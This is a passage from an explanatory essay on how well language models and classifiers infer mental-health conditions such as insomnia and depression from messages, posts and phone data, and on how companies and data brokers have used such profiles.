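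Language models can also read long stretches of conversation and write a rationale for each guess. Where a classifier might give someone a depression score of 0.7 without explanation, a language model might add that the person mentioned crying twice and cancelled three plans. A reader can then check whether those things happened and whether they justify the score. But the rationale is also generated text, and it can sound convincing even when the guess is wrong.

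### Ten models and the messages of 80 teenagers

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, tested all these abilities on private messages. They studied 80 adolescents aged 12 to 18 who had filled in eight short questionnaires and donated their Instagram direct messages. Their friends, who wrote most of the messages, had not consented. The participants came from a larger US study that deliberately recruited many young people at risk of suicide. According to the abstract, all 80 had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, although the larger study also enrolled teenagers at low risk.

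The archives contained 2.41 million messages and typically covered about two years. The models received only messages from the 30 days before each questionnaire, because the questions were about the past month. Software had removed names and other identifying details. The input recorded that someone had sent a photo or video, but not what it showed.

The team used ten language models that write out their reasoning, from families including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the messages never left the team's secure computers. The team ran each model five times per prediction and took the median answer.

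A month of messages can contain a lot of irrelevant chat, so the team compared four ways of presenting the messages to a model. The simplest was to give the model all of them in batches. Another was to have the model first write structured notes on the 25 conversations that scored highest for length, recency and the teenager's share of the messages. The other two searched the messages for relevant passages, one using the questionnaire's wording and the other using phrases closer to the way people talk. For sleep, one such phrase was a template for "someone can't sleep because they keep doing something".

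Searching with everyday phrases gave the most consistent improvement. These are the average results of the ten models with that method:

| Questionnaire | Closeness of scores | In the correct quarter of the scale | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about mental health | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 |
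| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 |
| Support from friends | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 |

The models did best on the three questionnaires about events that can happen in the messages themselves, such as a teenager telling a friend about self-harm, a racial slur, or the news that someone has blocked them. Even for these topics, the correlations were modest. The highest was 0.38, so the predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the teenagers said they talked about mental health.

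For sleep, the correlation was 0.05 with this method and between 0.04 and 0.11 with the other three. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for 0.25% of the variation. In a sample of 80, it is indistinguishable from zero, but a true correlation of up to about 0.27 can't be ruled out.

The models did no better when they chose an answer to each sleep question separately. They picked the teenager's exact answer 22 to 24% of the time. One question had five possible answers and the other had four, so picking at random would have been right 22.5% of the time.

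### Why close scores can fail to tell people apart

Many readers would take a closeness of 73.9% for sleep as a fairly good result. The measure depends on how far the predicted total is from the one the teenager reported:

closeness = 1 − (difference between the totals ÷ largest possible difference)

Scores on the sleep questionnaire range from 0 to 7, so the largest possible difference between a predicted and an actual score is 7 points. A closeness of 73.9% means the predictions were wrong by about 1.8 points on average.

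A program that ignored the messages and predicted 3.5 for everyone could do almost as well, even though it would give the worst and best sleepers the same score. It would never be wrong by more than 3.5 points, so its closeness would be at least 50%. If the teenagers' totals were spread evenly from 0 to 7, it would be wrong by 2 points on average and have a closeness of 71%. If most totals were near the middle, its closeness would be higher.

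Predicted scores can even be close to the real ones while ranking people in reverse order. Suppose three teenagers report totals of 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8. The average error is 0.8 points, which gives a closeness of 89%, but the model ranks the teenager with the least disturbed sleep as the one with the most. A much weaker version of this occurred with the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others, where the predictions had a closeness of 83.3% but a slightly negative correlation with the real scores.

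One cause is that the models tended to give answers near the middle. Their predictions of how much the teenagers compared themselves with others were less than half as spread out as the teenagers' own scores. Predictions near the middle reduce the average error because they are seldom very wrong. But they obscure who differs from the average, which anyone trying to find the teenagers who need help has to know.

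Correlation can be high even when a model puts every score two points too high. Ding and colleagues therefore also calculated the concordance correlation coefficient, which such errors lower. For sleep it was 0.04, so the models failed on that measure too.

### Why a late message does not show disturbed sleep

The sleep questionnaire had only two questions. One asked how often the teenager used social media in the hour before falling asleep, and the other asked how much they felt it had interfered with their sleep over the past month.

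If a teenager sends a message at 00:40, they were using Instagram at that time. To answer the question about the last hour before sleep, a model also needs the time they fell asleep, which could have been one o'clock or four. To answer the question about interference, it needs evidence of whether the teenager slept badly and whether they blame social media for it. The message shows neither, since they may have stayed up for a friend's birthday and slept until noon.

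An early last message doesn't show that someone stayed off social media before sleep. In one case that Ding and colleagues examined, a model inferred that a teenager probably didn't use social media before sleep because their last message of the day usually came at about 5 p.m. and was rarely later than 8 p.m. But the model had only direct messages, and someone can watch videos on Instagram until 2 a.m. without sending any. The same model found nothing in the messages connecting social media with poor sleep and answered the question about interference with a zero, treating missing evidence as evidence that there was no problem.

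The models also used evidence other than timestamps. Ding and colleagues analysed 204 of the written rationales, half from the more accurate predictions and half from the less accurate. In those about sleep, mentions of trouble sleeping made up 53.3% of the evidence that the models cited. Such mentions are more relevant than the time of a message, but they don't show whether social media caused the trouble. A teenager might write "can't sleep" because of an exam the next day.

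The same problem affected the other questionnaires about feelings. One model identified messages in which friends listened to a teenager, comforted them and offered practical help, and it predicted 3.8 out of 4 for support. The teenager had reported 0. Ding and colleagues point out that people may receive more supportive messages because they need more support, which could help explain the negative correlation for support. In another case, a model predicted the maximum belonging score of 7 from affectionate messages, but the person had reported 2. These are extreme examples from the less accurate half, but they show that a model can describe messages correctly and still misjudge the person.

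For the more visible events, the mistakes were often about who was involved. One model combined a teenager's replies to friends' disclosures with mentions of suicidal thoughts and predicted a score of 3.5 for talk about mental health, when the teenager had reported 0. The more accurate rationales distinguished insults aimed at the participant from those aimed at someone else. A reader could spot this kind of error by comparing the rationale with the messages, but could not spot the error about support that way because the only evidence against it was the teenager's own answer.

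### How much the result rules out

The study is too small to give precise figures, and teenagers at high risk may write about distress differently from other people. Ding and colleagues chose models they could run on their own computers and whose reasoning they could read, so they did not test the strongest commercial systems. They also tested only one platform and one month of messages at a time.

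The sleep measure also limits what the result can show about insomnia. A teenager who lies awake for hours because of anxiety, with their phone in another room, could truthfully score 0 on both questions. Another could scroll in bed every night, sleep well and score 4 out of 7. Even a perfect prediction of this score would therefore not show who had insomnia disorder. The result is evidence that one specific complaint can't be inferred from messages, but a test against an insomnia questionnaire might give a different result.

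Ding and colleagues argue that better models would not solve the basic problem, because no model can detect a feeling that the messages don't express. That is right if the aim is to establish what someone feels, but a prediction can still be useful if the clues tend to accompany the outcome. Eichstaedt and colleagues found that the wording of Facebook posts predicted a later diagnosis of depression better than chance, even though the posts did not prove that anyone was depressed.

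The Facebook model had learned from patients with known diagnoses which words tended to come before a diagnosis. The ten language models had no such examples, so they could use only clues that seemed relevant, and some of these, such as a supportive message, can be misleading. A classifier trained on thousands of teenagers' messages and sleep questionnaires might find patterns that the language models missed, as the trained classifier did with the hospital patients' sentences, but eighty people are far too few to test this.

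### Predicting a teenager's mood from a phone

*Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports a more encouraging result. A team led by Isaac Treves found that large language models could use data from teenagers' phones to predict depressed moods that would emerge within days. The models did better than older algorithms, according to the announcement. The team is now developing an app that would respond to such a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive thoughts.

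This is consistent with the findings of Ding and colleagues, because the two teams were predicting different things. Ding and colleagues tried to predict how teenagers would rate the past month and whether one would report more trouble than another. Treves and colleagues tried to predict a mood that had not yet appeared. A person's mood today is often a good guide to their mood tomorrow, so a model can forecast mood partly by recognising how someone feels now. To show that it adds anything, the model has to be more accurate than simply assuming that tomorrow will be like today.

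What the teenagers were writing also matters. Treves describes it as "smartphone text entries". An entry about a teenager's day contains their own account of it, whereas a message to a friend may not mention how they feel. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (2025) studied the easier case. Adolescents who had lost interest or pleasure in things wrote short daily entries during therapy, and a language model rated how active and engaged they seemed. Its ratings agreed with an established questionnaire. The study had 38 participants, according to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents*. The model was summarising what they had chosen to tell the researchers, which is useful to a therapist but is weak evidence of what a stranger could learn from their chats.

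Diaries seem to fall into the same category. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that a language model detected depression in personal diaries with a sensitivity of 92.9% without additional training. That is far better than the model without additional training did with the patients' completed sentences. The difference may be due to the people or the models in the two studies, but people also write about their feelings in diaries.

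Phones also record behaviour that involves no writing, such as how long someone stays at home and which apps they use. Aalbers and colleagues (2026) cite earlier models of this kind that detected depression with a sensitivity of 72.5 to 75%, but describe the research as in its infancy. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge such a model, since a model that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%.

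*Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues, 2026) combined sensor data with teenagers' own reports in an app to predict several risks, including insomnia. The study was small, with 103 participants. Because the method depends partly on asking people about themselves, someone who had only their posts could not use it.

### Guesses from calendars, contacts and photos

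In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what an ordinary app could work out about its users. They built a program called Priva-See and paid 465 people in the United States to run it on their phones. It collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. It did not use posts or their timing.

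Two language models from Meta's Llama family searched this material for sensitive facts, one in the text and the other in the photos. A further step selected the five guesses about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The process took less than three minutes on average. The participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

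Only 2.6% of the guesses, about 60 of the 2,325, concerned mental health. Some of those that participants confirmed were very specific. Priva-See inferred that one person had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took the drug Concerta, based partly on a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. It inferred that another person was having psychiatric treatment, based on a calendar full of counselling and psychiatrist appointments.

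In these cases, the app found information that people had written down for themselves, which is closer to finding a disclosure than to inferring a condition from behaviour. This seriously threatens privacy, perhaps more than a doubtful guess based on the time of a tweet does. But it doesn't show that a language model can detect depression in someone who has left no such record.

The accuracy figure also measures something different from the results of Ding and colleagues. Priva-See chose what to guess, so it could pick the topics with the best evidence. If a participant had depression but nothing on the phone indicated it, Priva-See could guess where they lived instead, and the missed depression would not count as an error. The 48.8% is therefore similar to a positive predictive value averaged over many topics, and does not measure sensitivity. In the Instagram study, the models had to estimate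 the same eight scores for everyone. They could answer that the evidence was insufficient, but the team excluded those answers as invalid.

Some of Priva-See's guesses were also easy to get right. About a quarter concerned location, which the phone had supplied. Nearly as many referred to "you or someone close to you", so they could be right if a relative or friend had the condition. But participants sometimes marked a guess as wrong when it was true of their husband or daughter, or had once been true of them. Such a guess could still be useful to an advertiser or expose somebody else's illness.

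Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, were right about people's age group and gender only 24.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the brokers had to get those two facts right, while Priva-See could select which facts to infer. The team also regards Priva-See's accuracy as a minimum, since they used eight graphics processors and ten photos per person, while a large company could use tens of thousands of processors and the whole photo library. That seems right for facts that people have recorded somewhere on their phones. More computing power would help a company find a recorded appointment at a sleep clinic, but it would not reveal why someone with no such record was sending messages at 00:40.

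## Who is misclassified, and how often

The random forest that Sakib and colleagues trained on word counts flagged 71.6% of the people labelled as having insomnia and 33.4% of the others. Among 1,000 adults, 100 of whom had insomnia, it would flag about 72 of those 100, miss about 28, and wrongly flag about 301 of the other 900. Only about 19% of the people it flagged would have insomnia.

The general formula for this share is:

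positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the same error rates, more of the flags are correct when insomnia is more common:

| People with insomnia, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 301 | 19% | 67% |
| 300 | 215 | 234 | 48% | 68% |
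| 500 | 358 | 167 | 68% | 69% |

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classifies correctly, hardly changes from row to row, so a flagged person can't use it to judge how likely the flag is to be right. A program that never flags anyone is useless, but it is 90% accurate if 100 of the 1,000 people have insomnia.

Sakib and colleagues' sample is close to the bottom row of the table, and the general public is closer to the top row. If 100 in 1,000 people have insomnia, a model with the same sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 8% for half its flags to be correct.

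These figures are only illustrations, because the error rates come from a hand-balanced sample that left out many of the people hardest to classify. The model would probably make more mistakes on the general public.

### Models trained on tweets and tested on patients

Error rates can also change when researchers study people diagnosed by a clinician instead of people who seem to have a condition. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They collected three sets of Twitter users whom earlier researchers would have counted as having the illness: 861 followers of a support organisation's account, 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, and 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists had read in context and judged genuine.

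The team matched each set with users who hadn't mentioned schizophrenia and trained a model to tell the two groups apart by their words. They trained a fourth model on the posts of 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers, then tested all four models on another 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

| Label used for training | AUC on similar data | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients flagged | Volunteers wrongly flagged |
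|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Stated a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Stated a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Had a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The three models trained on proxy labels did well on data like their own but badly on the 29 patients and healthy volunteers. They classified 21%, 48% and 55% of these people correctly, whereas calling everyone a patient would have been right for 69%. The model trained on followers had the best result on its own data and the worst on this group, where its AUC of 0.20 means it usually gave a healthy volunteer a higher score than a patient.

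Followers of a support account can include carers, clinicians and charity workers, so this model picked out people who discuss mental health. It treated words such as "stigma" as evidence of schizophrenia and swearing as evidence against it. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked that they used their phone in day mode because they were mentally ill, and it missed a patient who swore a lot. The model trained on statements that psychiatrists had judged genuine missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

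With only nine volunteers, each mistake changes the false-positive rate by 11 percentage points, so these rates are very rough. The test also changed the platform, because the proxy labels came from Twitter but 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The team considered the language of the two platforms equivalent because a measure of similarity was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers. Yet the team treated 0.907 on a similar measure as a sign that the followers' language differed from the patients'. The change of platform may therefore explain some of the failure.

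### Changing only the label

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, avoided this problem by using the same people and platform throughout. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users who shared their tweets and filled in nine mental-health questionnaires. When the team defined depression by keywords in people's tweets, a model was 83.6% accurate, but accuracy fell to 57% when they used the questionnaire instead.

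The keyword result is partly circular, because the model predicted the labels from the same tweets that were used to assign them. The keywords did carry some information, since people who used them reported more severe depression on average. If 10% of a population had the condition, the team's error rates imply that 43% of the model's flags would be correct when judged by the keyword label, but only 14% when judged by the questionnaire.

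Proxy labels were common in the early research. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018. To label people, 25 studies used signs of affiliation, such as membership of a community, 17 used self-disclosure and 10 used keywords. Fourteen gave people a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Many studies combined methods or checked their labels by hand, but 33 accepted the initial labels without further checks. A few studies matched their comparison group, but the reviewers saw no other attempt to correct for unrepresentative samples.

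Some standards have since risen. A more recent review, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, includes only studies that used a formal measure of depression. But *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) still lists the clinical and real-world validity of these models among the questions the research has raised.

Even a true label can go out of date. A person who wrote in 2015 that they had depression may have recovered by 2018, but researchers may use that statement to label several years of posts. *Then and Now* (2022) notes that earlier researchers had not examined how this affects what a model learns. Owen (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, calls for larger datasets with precise dates of diagnosis. But *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) says that new data have become harder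 and more expensive to collect since Twitter and Reddit changed their terms and access limits.

### Flagging the wrong condition

A model can also correctly detect that someone is unwell but misidentify the condition. Kelley and colleagues trained a model to predict depression scores, then tested how well it predicted scores on the other questionnaires. It explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores, 2.5% in social anxiety and 4.1% in generalised anxiety. It also predicted schizotypy (traits that include unusual beliefs and perceptions) slightly better than depression. Its predictions for alcohol abuse and impulsivity were worse than guessing the average.

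Word scores added little to age and gender in explaining depression. A model that used all three explained 4.5% of the variation in depression, compared with 3.9% when the team shuffled the word scores among people.

Having more text helped only a little. The model explained 4.3% of the variation in depression among the quarter of participants with the most tweets. The team also trained classifiers on the 476 people who had written the most, the same number as in the 2013 study by De Choudhury and colleagues. The best classifier was right 59% of the time, compared with about 70% in the earlier study. The samples had different shares of people with depression, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result gives little support to the earlier finding.

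Posting at night was no more specific to any one condition than word use was. People who tweeted relatively more at night tended to have higher scores for depression, apathy, impulsivity, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and schizotypy. All these links were weak, and none of the nine questionnaires was about insomnia. An analyst who treats night-time tweets as a sign of one condition will therefore often pick the wrong one.

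### Moving a model to another platform

Someone may also use a model on a different platform from the one that supplied its training data. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested models that detect depression in individuals and found that performance dropped substantially between platforms. They also identified confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works.

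Newer language models have not removed the problem. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. On other posts from the same collection, their AUC was at least 0.983. For the three models that the researchers considered independent of the test data, it fell to 0.637–0.685 on Reddit and 0.596–0.611 on Twitter.

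Some of that fall comes from a change in what the labels meant. Pall and Yadav converted the emotion labels on the Reddit and Twitter posts into conditions: sadness became depression, fear became anxiety and anger became stress, so someone annoyed about a late train would count as stressed. The posts were also much shorter, about 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection.

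The models also gave high probabilities to wrong answers. They classified only 41 to 47% of the tweets correctly, and their probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points on average, so a user who saw "95% likely" could be badly misled.

Pall and Yadav reduced this error by 88% with a correction that makes the probabilities less extreme. The correction left the AUC almost unchanged because it barely changes which posts score higher than others. Training the models further on a few hundred labelled posts from the new platform raised the AUC by 0.216 on average. But someone has to label those posts, and the labels can introduce the errors that Ernala and colleagues found.

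*StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a more successful transfer. After training on Reddit posts from communities about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, its model reached an F1 score of 82% at detecting stress in tweets and 81% in Reddit posts from a wider range of communities. Some signs of stress therefore seem to carry over between platforms. However, recognising a post about stress is easier than identifying people with a disorder, especially if they haven't written about it.

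### A difference by race

Pall and Yadav compare platforms, not groups of people, in what they call a fairness audit. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compares Black and White Facebook users in the United States. The 868 participants, half from each group, had filled in a depression questionnaire and agreed to share their posts. The two groups were similar in age and gender.

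White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants' use of these words did not vary with depression. Language about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging was also linked to depression only among White participants.

The team then trained separate models on each group and tested them on both. These are the correlations between predicted and reported depression for the best set of features:

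| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White participants explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants, but less than 2% among Black participants. A model trained entirely on Black participants also explained less than 2% among Black participants, which suggests that a lack of Black people in the training data is not the only problem.

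Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in features the researchers didn't measure, such as tone of voice. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, calls the first explanation premature. Wang objects that the researchers used BERT's embeddings without adapting the model to the task, and that their paper omits details such as the sizes of the training and test sets. Wang also finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White participants. It may have learned a weaker version of a pattern that is stronger in White participants' posts.

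De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that people who face prejudice may keep signs of mental illness out of public Facebook posts and reserve them for private conversations. Both letters give reasons to doubt the explanation, but the gap in performance remains. In 2026, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* still described the evidence for a racial difference as emerging.

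A weaker correlation doesn't show whether a model would wrongly flag more Black people, miss more of them, or both. But Rai and colleagues also found that Black participants used "I" more, whatever their level of depression, so a model that treats "I" as a warning sign could wrongly flag more of them. Sakib and colleagues' word-count model also counted "I" towards insomnia, but they did not report error rates by race.

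### Other people at risk of a wrong flag

Night workers, new parents and carers could plausibly be flagged wrongly, but the studies described here give no separate false-positive rates for these groups. Sakib and colleagues also excluded some of the people whose hours might have caused errors.

Some models are designed in ways that make such errors easy to foresee. *Anxious Depression Prediction in Real-time Social Data* (2019) treats activity between midnight and 6 a.m. as evidence of disturbed sleep, restlessness and overthinking. Its timing feature is 1 if a person posts two or more tweets in those hours and 0 otherwise. A night-shift worker who tweets twice in those hours therefore gets the same value as someone who tweets twice because they can't sleep. The model also uses other features, so timing alone may not decide the result.

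Its list of words associated with anxious depression includes "insomnia", "sleepless", "tired" and "bored". A person who jokes about their "insomnia" after staying up to finish a television series could match on both words and timing. A carer exhausted by a relative who wakes every two hours could also match, and might need help, though not for insomnia disorder. The case of the healthy volunteer who joked about being mentally ill shows that jokes can mislead a model, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

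People writing in a second language may also be misclassified. A learner with a small vocabulary may repeat a few simple words, such as "bad" and "no", which would raise their LIWC scores for negative emotion and negation. Habits from a first language could have the opposite effect. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person singular pronouns were not important features in the model. The researchers suggest that this is partly because people with depression often leave out the subject of a sentence when they write on Weibo, a Chinese platform. A Chinese speaker who did the same in English would use "I" less often, and a model trained on native English speakers could miss their depression. These are reasonable guesses that still need testing on people whose first language and mental health are both known.

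### Who is missed

The models miss many people even in favourable tests. The random forest missed 28% of the people labelled as having insomnia, although all of them had complained about it repeatedly. The models that Ernala and colleagues trained on proxy labels missed between 5 and 18 of the 20 patients.

People who say nothing about their condition are probably harder to find. Kelley and colleagues point out that someone who announces a diagnosis on Twitter isn't trying to conceal it, and is probably not one of the undiagnosed people early detection is meant to reach. Most patients in the schizophrenia study had private accounts, so a company or researcher collecting public posts would not have seen theirs. People who read without posting also leave little for a model to use.

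People whom the random forest does not flag may be wrongly reassured, because some of them have insomnia. If 10% of a population has insomnia, about 4.5% of those not flagged still have it.

### When a weak signal can still help

A model that is often wrong can still be useful for screening, meaning choosing whom to assess further. In Medical Xpress' *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024), Rai says that such models cannot diagnose mental disorders but show "immense promise" for screening. Among the 1,000 adults, the random forest would flag about 370, of whom 72 have insomnia. A random choice of 370 people would include only 37, so specialists who assessed the flagged group would find nearly twice as many cases with the same effort.

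The benefit is much smaller when the next step is a short questionnaire. Suppose a questionnaire detects 90% of people with insomnia and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If all 1,000 people take it, it finds 90 of the 100 cases. If only the people flagged by the model take it, it finds about 64, assuming that the model and the questionnaire make unrelated mistakes. Using the model first saves about 630 people a few minutes each but leaves 26 more people with insomnia undetected, so it would usually be better to give everyone the questionnaire.

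Screening with such a model therefore makes sense only when assessment is too expensive to offer to everyone and the people it finds can get help. Someone must first measure the model's errors on a sample that resembles the people it will screen, including in how common the condition is. Eichstaedt and colleagues came closer to this than most, using diagnoses from medical records and a realistic share of people with depression, but they studied a single emergency department. The people running the screening must also treat a flag only as a reason to ask, because acting on it directly would affect everyone wrongly flagged. In groups for whom the model hardly works, such as the Black participants in the study by Rai and colleagues, screening would do little better than choosing people at random.

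Estimating how common a condition is in a population does not require being right about each person. If analysts know a model's error rates, they can correct for them:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the random forest flags 37.2% of people. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 33.4% and dividing by 38.2% gives the true figure of 10%. But the correction is very sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the false-positive rate in this population were 36% and the analysts used 33.4%, they would estimate that 16% of people had insomnia. Adding a million more people would not reduce this error, because it shifts the whole estimate in the same direction.

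Trends over time are safer if the error rates and the mix of users stay the same. News events can change either, as when more people in Minnesota tweeted at night during the 2020 protests. *Language based public mental health monitoring from social media data*, a summary of one study that estimated depression and anxiety in populations, notes that the study used Twitter data from 2019 and 2020 and that other years and platforms need their own validation. Analysts can validate a model by regularly surveying a random sample of the population and comparing the answers with the model's estimates.

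## Who uses such profiles, and what happens to the people profiled

Advertisers, social media companies, schools and governments use software to guess people's feelings, health or opinions from what they do online. Nobody has shown that a person lost a job, an insurance policy or anything else solely because software inferred from their posts that they had insomnia. But insomnia appears by name on lists that data companies have offered for sale, and people judged to be depressed or suicidal have faced documented consequences. In most of those cases, the judgment was based on something the person had written or shown, not on a statistical pattern in when or how they posted.

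### Facebook and the moods of teenagers

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page Facebook document about the emotions of young people, some only 14. Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* reports that the document described algorithms that used teenagers' posts and contacts to tell when they felt "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". It also explained how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost", and set out a typical week, with Monday to Thursday for building confidence and the weekend for showing off achievements. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) adds that the document indicated interest in helping advertisers find moments when young users were thinking about their looks or losing weight.

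Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), it wrote that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that a researcher in Australia had analyzed anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. Facebook conceded that the research had bypassed its usual review.

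Both accounts could be accurate. If a company tells advertisers that 15-year-olds tend to feel worst on Monday evenings, an advertiser can buy ads for 15-year-olds on Monday evenings without any tool that identifies which of them feel bad. The campaign would still be aimed at a low mood, even though many of the teenagers who saw the ads would be cheerful.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she testified, the company treated that as a good time to sell her a beauty product, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*. She wrote in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*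 (2025) that the company based these judgements on posts people had written or deleted, photos, comments, private conversations, and information from data brokers about their spending, health and browsing. She described the practice as widespread throughout her time there.

Wynn-Williams worked on policy and communications, not on the advertising system. She supports her account of how the targeting worked with 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for estimating personality traits, including emotional stability, from people's communications. A patent application shows that a company thought of a method, but not that it used it.

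Some internal messages are harder to reconcile with Facebook's denial. Grassley (2025), then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. As staff discussed how to answer *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't deny targeting people based on their insecurities or feelings. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

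Sherman, a senior privacy officer, doubted that Facebook could truthfully rule out such targeting, but that doesn't prove the company had a tool for it. Ordinary behavioural targeting selects people by what they click on, and mood affects what people click on, so Sherman may have meant only that nobody could promise that targeting was unconnected to mood. The published extracts are too short to tell.

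By September 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not questioned the accuracy of the messages, according to *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), a release from Senator Grassley's office. Instead, it had sent research that was already public and pointed to a policy on new targeting segments that it adopted after the 2017 article. The senators had obtained a draft presentation, intended for brands and agencies among others, of a 2014 Facebook study on which emotional triggers lead young people to share branded content. They believe the presentation contradicts the denial, but general findings from the study's 1,000 respondents would not let an advertiser pick out a particular unhappy teenager. In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had still not fully answered their questions.

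Facebook studied young people's emotions with advertisers in mind. The claim that it sold access to individual teenagers when they felt lowest rests mainly on one former employee's testimony. No published record of an advertising campaign confirms this claim or shows how the ads affected the teenagers who saw them.

### Lists of people who can't sleep

Much of the advertising trade takes place outside the social media platforms. Data companies sort people into audience segments, named groups that advertisers can pay to reach. In *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023), the news organisation The Markup analysed a list of 650,000 segments from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. Some segments were for people with a propensity for insomnia or depression, or likely symptoms of either. Others described personality, such as "Neuroticism – Easily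 Deflated". The file dated from May 2021, so these segments may no longer be in use. Microsoft took the file down when The Markup asked about it.

Words such as "propensity" and "likely" suggest that the companies inferred many of these conditions. The file named each segment and its supplier but did not describe the method, so it is impossible to tell whether the content or timing of anyone's posts helped put them in the insomnia group.

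The Markup illustrates how a segment leads to an ad. Suppose you open an article about depression because a close friend has it. While the page loads, an advertising platform offers the ad space to bidders, along with your device's advertising ID, your IP address and often your rough location. One bidder finds your device in a segment for people interested in depression and bids for a company that sells antidepressants. If the bid wins, you see the company's ad a few milliseconds later, even though your friend is the one with depression.

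Data brokers also sell health information directly. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans’ Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) spent two months asking brokers what mental-health data they had, telling them that she was a researcher. Of the 37 firms she contacted, 26 replied and 11 were willing to sell. The ten most engaged firms advertised data on people with conditions including depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and insomnia. One offered the names and postal addresses of people with depression and several other conditions, while others offered only totals or records without names. It was often unclear which kind of data a buyer would get.

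One firm priced its data at 20 cents a record for 10,000 records and 6 cents a record for 435,780, or about $26,000 for the larger set. Others wanted $75,000 or more for a year's access. All ten firms asked what Kim intended to do with the data, but she saw little sign that they checked her answers. One firm's representative told her she could use the data freely as long as she didn't contact the people in it.

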